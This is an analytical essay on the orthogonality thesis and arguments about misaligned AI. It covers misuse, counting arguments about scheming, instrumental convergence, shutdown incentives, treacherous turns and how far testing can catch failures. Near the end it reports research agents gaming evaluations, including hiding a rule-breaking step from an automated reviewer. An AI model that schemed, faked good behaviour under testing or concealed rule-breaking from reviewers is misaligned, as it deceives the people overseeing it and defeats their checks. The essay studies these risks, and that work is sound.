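Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss this case for AGI, meaning a future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. They call an AI aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. An aligned AGI would work towards terrible outcomes if those people had malicious goals, and it might be powerful enough for a small group to use it to subjugate everyone else. A would-be dictator could not rely on a badly misaligned AGI for this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment may reduce the danger of an AI taking control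 for itself while increasing the danger that people will misuse it.

The weak form implies that there is no guarantee a superintelligence would recognize a dictator's orders as wrong and refuse them. Someone who doubts that an intelligent agent could want paperclips for their own sake has less reason to doubt that one could want to dominate people, because some people do. Armstrong argues that if any human has ever had a certain goal, people who can build human-level AI could build one with that goal, for example by making a digital copy of that person's mind.

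Alignment need not lead to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that an AGI might be aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, and then no group could turn it against the rest. But its designers would have to choose to make it that way. They could also modify a safe AGI to share their own malevolent goals, and a thief who stole a copy could do much the same.

The methods that make an AI kinder can often make it crueller. For example, a group with cruel preferences could supply the human ratings that developers use to train language models. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback instead. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, its inventors acknowledged that this variant makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". They also cite evidence that a small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. The reversed sign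 that taught GPT-2 to write only sexually explicit text was an accident, but someone could have made the same change on purpose.

These are facts about current methods, and none of them follows from the weak form. It also does not establish who could build a harmful superintelligence, how long it would take or whether any known method would work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's evidence comes mostly from today's language models, and they make only tentative claims about how much each technique would raise the risk of a catastrophe involving AGI.

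### Agents that accept correction and systems without goals

The design space also contains agents that let people correct them, agents whose goals drift over time, and systems that have no goals. One critic complains that people use the Orthogonality Thesis to assume, without argument, that an AI must have a fixed goal and resist any change to it, so that its builders have only one chance to get the goal right. The weak form does not imply this, because it leaves open what most intelligent systems are like.

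The weak form also gives some support to the idea that obedient agents are possible. Paid workers can follow instructions that change from day to day, so "do whatever the owner now asks" seems to be a tractable goal, at least when the instructions themselves are tractable. This inference does not cover letting the owner rewrite the agent's goal, because that concerns the agent's own mind.

An agent that accepts correction can still be dangerous, depending on who controls it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match people's goals now, from dynamic alignment, in which they still match after people change their minds. A dynamically aligned AI would let well-meaning owners correct their mistakes. It would also be more useful to a dictator, who could revise a long and complicated plan and still rely on the AI to carry it out.

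Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest some designs that might reduce the danger of a takeover without making misuse easier. One is an AI that follows learned rules of thumb and does not plan. Another is an AI with a limited goal, such as having fun tonight, rather than an unlimited one, such as maximising pleasure. A system with no goals would have no reason of its own to take over. But such systems are less useful to people who want an AI to get things done in the world, who therefore have an incentive to build agents instead.

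## Does the weak form make misaligned AI likely?

The weak form concerns which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. Suppose that training could give an AI any one of a million tractable goals, and that only one of them is benign. If all the goals are equally likely, the chance of getting the benign one is one in a million. But developers do not choose goals at random. If their training makes the benign goal w times as likely as each of the others, then

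P(benign) = w / (w + 999,999).

| w | Chance of the benign goal | Chance of some other goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 1% |

Each of the million goals has a possible agent in every row, so the weak form is true in every row and cannot help us decide which one we are in. It would be true even if training could only produce the benign goal.

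Ordinary intentions can make an outcome more likely by a factor of 100,000,000. Six letters chosen at random spell "kettle" about once in 309 million attempts, yet someone who means to type "kettle" usually manages it. But AI developers may be much worse at instilling goals than typists are at hitting keys. Nobody knows how large the factor is for AI developers, or how many possible goals there are. If there were a trillion goals instead of a million, a factor of 100,000,000 would leave only a 0.01% chance of the benign one.

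These figures are also for a single system. If each system has a 1% chance of being misaligned and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred is misaligned is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. (Systems that share training methods would be more likely to go right or wrong together.)

### Cooper's charge of equivocation

Sasha Cooper's essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people in AI safety of sliding between three claims:

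- It is theoretically possible to combine high intelligence with almost any motivation, so an AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so people should be cautious until they have good reason to think otherwise.
- Intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so AI is almost certain to be incompatible with human life.

Cooper thinks the claim of theoretical possibility is trivial to defend, the claim of a substantial chance is plausible but needs its own evidence, and the claim of near-certainty is much harder to defend. Cooper accuses people of arguing only for the first claim and then acting as if they had established one of the others.

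Cooper's two small polls, in which the answers changed with the wording, are weak evidence that this happens. In the reworded poll, someone had also commented early on that the statistical reading was clearly false, which presumably discouraged others from choosing it. Cooper's own guess is very wide: between 20% and 80% of the effective altruists who know the thesis read it statistically. (Effective altruists are members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.)

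Cooper also found examples in print. The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario that people most associate with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, wrote that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to. Miles's question is fair, but developers are at least aiming at the target, and we can't tell from the size of the space how good their aim is.

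Even the independence claim would not make misalignment nearly certain. Suppose training favours the benign goal by a factor of 10⁸ at every level of intelligence. An AI's intelligence would then be no evidence about its goal, just as the independence claim says, and 99% of AIs would be benign. The pessimistic conclusion also requires something like a random draw of goals.

Cooper lists several ways intelligence and friendly goals might go together in practice. Cooper thinks the most important may be that nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with. If such an AI is not vastly harder to build than any other, most AIs will be like that. Developers might also find it easiest to copy evolved brains, or might build AIs as limited services instead of general agents. Cooper does not say how likely any of these is.

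### "Absent a special effort"

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom moves quickly from what is possible to what may happen. He warns that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity and concern for others. He leaves open whether people could deliberately build one that does, but says it is just as possible, and "technically a lot easier", to build one that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. He takes this to suggest that, "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence may have some such goal.

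Belrose complained that Bostrom treats what is possible as probable, which she called a "possibility-therefore-probability fallacy." She thought this was the most straightforward reading of the two relevant chapters. She made the complaint in the online discussion of *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (2024), her recorded conversation with the social psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush.

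Ryan Greenblatt read the same passage as making two separate points. The first is that orthogonality rules out assuming that everything will be fine, and the second is that simple goals would be more likely because they are technically easier to give an AI. Greenblatt rejects the second point, but he doesn't think Bostrom inferred it from the mere possibility of an AI having such goals. He does think Bostrom is partly to blame for misreadings, because Bostrom could have named that fallacy and said he wasn't endorsing it.

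Greenblatt's reading fits the wording better. If some goals are easier to build than others, that is a reason to consider them more likely. The weak form alone does not provide such a reason. But ease of building looks like a weaker reason to expect misaligned AI now than it did in 2014. A programmer who had to write out an AI's goal by hand would find "calculate pi" far easier than "be good to people". Developers of language models instead start with an enormous amount of human writing, and it is probably easier for them to produce a system that usually tries to help people than one that cares about nothing but pi.

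Bostrom's conditional also includes the words "absent a special effort." Developers now put a good deal of effort into how their models behave, so the conditional could be true and still not describe our situation. We still need to know whether that effort is enough.

### What an argument for likely misalignment has to add

To get from possible agents to probable ones, someone has to defend further premises about how people will build AI and what it will do:

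1. Training will give some capable AIs goals that their makers did not intend.
2. These errors will carry over to new situations and be large enough to cause serious harm.
3. Many of the resulting goals will give an AI reason to seek power or resources at people's expense. (This is where instrumental convergence comes in.)
4. People will fail to detect the problem, or fail to correct it in time.

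Premise 1 is enough for misalignment in the mildest sense. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system would be misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Misaligned AI is close to certain by that standard, but this kind of misalignment is not worrying. The argument needs the other premises to show that misalignment would be dangerous.

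The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has set out a longer argument that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070. He holds that building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. He also expects aligned agents to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents, he argues, will seek power over people, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, which will be a catastrophe.

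Small doubts about each step of Carlsmith's six-step argument compound. If each step has a 95% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a chance of 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If each has an 80% chance, this falls to 26%. The weak form is not one of the steps, but it removes an objection to two of them, namely that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to have good goals by itself.

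### Counting possible goals

Some people use a counting argument to support the premise about training. Carlsmith discusses one such argument about "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would do well in training as a means to that goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

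Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. There are "more" networks that memorise their training examples than networks that learn a general rule, because a general rule requires specific behaviour on new data and memorisation allows almost any. By this reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that memorises, but trained networks usually generalise.

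Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 ways of assigning an answer to every problem. Among the assignments that get the 992 training problems right, all but a tiny fraction get most of the others wrong. Counting assignments would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but in practice it generalises.

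Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad assignments. The experiment deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else, yet their parameters were quite similar to those of networks that work well. Ordinary training instead reached 98.5% accuracy on new data. So bad networks are possible, as the weak form says bad agents are, but ordinary training did not lead to them.

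According to Belrose and Pope, the counting argument goes wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat every possible outcome as equally likely unless we have a reason not to. A May 2026 essay, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem with this principle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the line's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. "A random line" has no definite meaning until we say how we choose it, and the same is true of "a random goal".

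How the possibilities are divided can directly affect estimates of risk. *What are the odds?* (2025) includes a calculation in which one of the things that might prevent doom is split into two equally likely kinds. One of these kinds could not occur in the dangerous scenario, so the calculated chance of doom rises to 9.375%. This increase comes only from dividing the possibilities more finely, without any new information about AI.

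### Hubinger's answer

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to count functions, meaning complete lists of which answer goes with which input. He thinks a sound argument has to count the ways of implementing each function, because simple functions can be implemented in far more ways than complex ones.

Suppose some data points lie on a line, and we choose among all programs 200 bits long. If 20 bits are enough to specify the line, the other 180 can be anything, so 2¹⁸⁰ programs produce it. A program that memorises the points and does something arbitrary elsewhere might need 100 bits, which leaves 100 free. Even if there are 2⁶⁰ of these arbitrary patterns, only 2⁶⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁶⁰ programs produce them. About a million (2²⁰) times as many produce the line, so this way of counting correctly predicts that the program will generalise.

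This answers the parody, but it also changes the argument. It now requires showing that schemers have more implementations in total, weighted by how likely training is to reach them, and not just that schemers could have many goals. Belrose objected that an argument based on the actual probabilities in training is not a counting argument. Hubinger said he would be happy to count the possible settings of a real network, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it. They agree that counting functions is a mistake, but neither has the measurement that would settle the matter.

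Another difficulty with the parody is that developers can catch a network that has memorised its examples by giving it new problems, but a schemer would solve those too, because it wants to look good. One reader of the essay commented that every goal is compatible with good performance in training if the AI is clever enough to pretend. Successful generalisation in today's networks is therefore good evidence that they learn the rules behind their data, but weaker evidence about why a much more capable system would follow those rules.

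Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability does not establish such a low one. They offer other reasons, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. But they only sketch these reasons and leave a fuller treatment for later, so the figure is best taken as their opinion.

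In the discussion of the 2026 essay, one participant still thought that counting was a useful place to start. This person gave a randomly chosen superintelligence a fantastically small chance of being friendly, then raised it to about 20% to account for training on human text, and to about 50% to account for further training. The participant admitted that these were the first numbers that came to mind, but the final estimate depends almost entirely on what training is assumed to do.

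The essay answers with an analogy from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain or something similar. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. Similarly, the essay argues that we do not know how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably favours AIs that don't kill us.

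### How far would errors spread?

Training sometimes gives an AI the wrong goal. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. In another experiment, an AI that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to value the keys, and where there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

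The coin experiment also shows that some of these errors are easy to fix. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the AI learned to go to the coin. Countless other strange rules would have fitted the new training data equally well, but the AI learned none of them. However, the researchers could watch the error happen and knew that the coin's position was the problem. Someone who did not know this might have varied the colour of the walls instead.

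Thorstad accepts that errors like these will continue, but doubts that they will grow into the kind that leads to disaster. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything people would lose. Thorstad thinks crude mistakes are plausible if designers have to write goals as simple formulas. Language models, by contrast, learn a great deal about what people want. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

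The conversation is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a terrible plan. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it could carry out the plan, because a system can answer a moral question correctly without caring about the answer. GPT-4o also began recommending electrocution after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code. But Thorstad's criticism does not depend on this conversation. People who expect small errors to become catastrophic have to explain why, and small game-playing systems with faulty goals do not show that this will happen.

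Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to supply an explanation. They agree that most known cases in which AIs exploit badly specified goals are benign. Their model is about what happens when capability increases while the goal stays fixed. A designer has true preferences r*, which are too complex to write down, and the AI maximises an approximation r̂. Both score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. If the designer conveys these preferences in a message of k bits, then

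k ≥ I(r*; r̂),

where I(r*; r̂) is the amount of information that the approximation contains about the true preferences.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this amount would have to be impractically large for a very capable AI to be safe. In the same model, an AI that acted at random would be harmless. For instance, a robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. If the AI's capability were limited to the right degree, it would avoid catastrophe and still produce something useful.

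This argument is more careful than the counting argument because it specifies the conditions under which errors become disastrous. It applies only to an AI that knows its environment and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. An AI that imitates human actions, or whose designers keep correcting its goal, might not meet these conditions, and the theorem doesn't give a probability that real systems will.

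In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the pessimistic premise without such conditions. They hold that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. A critical review, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution rather than a theory that data could refute. The weak form does not help them answer this objection, because it is only the claim that AIs with such preferences could exist.

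### Would most goals lead an AI to seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would seek the same means. If the claim is true, a misaligned AI could be dangerous even if its goal has nothing to do with people. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests the claim for an agent whose goal we know nothing about. He represents this ignorance with a random utility function that does not favour any outcome in advance.

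Suppose the only possible outcomes are paperclips, blankets and thumbtacks. One path leaves all three open, while the other leads only to thumbtacks. Two thirds of random agents like paperclips or blankets best, so they prefer the first path. The remaining third like thumbtacks best and don't care which path they take. If these agents toss a coin, 5/6 of all agents take the first path. Tarsney proves a general version of this result. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

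Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what a random agent would do in all such choices. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out and get a 50% chance of each of the others, or raise the chance of one to 60% and leave the others at 20% each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one should rule out the bad one, since this guarantees success, while the other option gives only an 80% chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should raise the chance of that outcome, since 60% is better than 50%. We can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

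Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that it may not help much in predicting behaviour. It is more useful if an AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that can bring about whatever it likes. It may be of little use in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. Tarsney also says he has not argued that real AIs will have random goals. They might predictably have goals that make them uninterested in power, or that make their power harmless.

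Thorstad reaches a more sceptical conclusion by separating three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. He thinks the argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, and that the case for the first two does not establish it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many things, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

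The example works because Thorstad has other goals that limit the pursuit of money. An agent that wanted only paperclips would have no such limits, and according to the weak form, such an agent is possible. Whether developers will build one again depends on training.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which people often cite as proof that most AIs would avoid being switched off. In their model, an agent that shuts down stays in one state for ever, while an agent that keeps running can reach many states. If we shuffle the values an agent gives to the states, the highest will usually land on a state other than shutdown, and in this sense most sets of values favour staying on.

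Thorstad shows how much this depends on the number of states by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network that the agent can enter but never leave, made up of harmless states such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most sets of values favour going there, so designers could easily make AIs harmless. If that seems implausible, perhaps because an intelligent agent would regard Dreamland as little different from shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

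Shuffling an agent's values also reveals little about how the agent came to have them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling Thorstad's values would favour a crime, such as robbery, blackmail or murder, but it isn't luck that Thorstad doesn't want to commit one. This is Belrose and Pope's objection about networks, applied to values. The number of bad possibilities matters only if the process that selects among the possibilities is something like a random draw.

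Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither shows that power-seeking AI is unlikely, and both think a serious estimate of its likelihood requires facts about how developers train AIs and what situations those AIs will face.

### Would anyone notice?

Even if training often went wrong, developers might catch the faulty systems before releasing them. Suppose that 10% of new systems are seriously misaligned, that developers catch 90% of those in testing, and that every aligned system passes. The misaligned share of the systems that pass is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%. If the misaligned systems recognise the tests and behave well, so that developers catch only 10% of them, the share is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.90), or about 9.1%. That is barely below the original 10%, even though nearly every released system would have an excellent record.

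Bostrom calls the extreme case a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once nobody can resist it. Because this is possible, good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems, but it is not evidence of misalignment. A test that aligned and misaligned systems pass equally often leaves the estimate unchanged, at 10% in this example.

The people or programs that check an AI can also make mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if AIs do alignment research, their work could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither humans nor AIs notice, even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system.

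In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied an easier version of the task, in which existing tests can measure success. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, power-seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). Teams of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train these failures out of small language models with up to seven billion parameters. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one processor.

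For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five tests. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving only on the easiest test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

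The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also helped on tests that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better in almost every comparison. When the agents tried to improve on only one test, though, the results did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a typical random error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was.

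These results are evidence against the view that misalignment is always hard to fix once someone can measure it. In an early trial on a much larger system, an AI agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, after which that version scored close to the released model on the ten failures. But the study covers only failures that people already know how to test for. Some of them, such as making claims that a source does not support, may have little to do with a model's goals.

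Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and found cheating in 2.4%, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules so that an automated reviewer would approve it. The agents were supposed to be doing useful work, so this is a more natural example of unintended behaviour than a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. The figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and it does not show that any agent had cheating, or a high score, as a final goal.

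Rates like this depend heavily on the circumstances. The models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned on bad examples also varied widely, but that experiment measures how easily harmful training undoes a model's good behaviour, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a developer tries 1,000 situations and sees no serious misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that handled a million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but no benchmark gives a model a genuine opportunity to take control of anything important. If Tarsney is right, an AI is most likely to seek near-absolute power when it has a good chance of getting it, so the tests leave out the case in which instrumental convergence would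 matter most.
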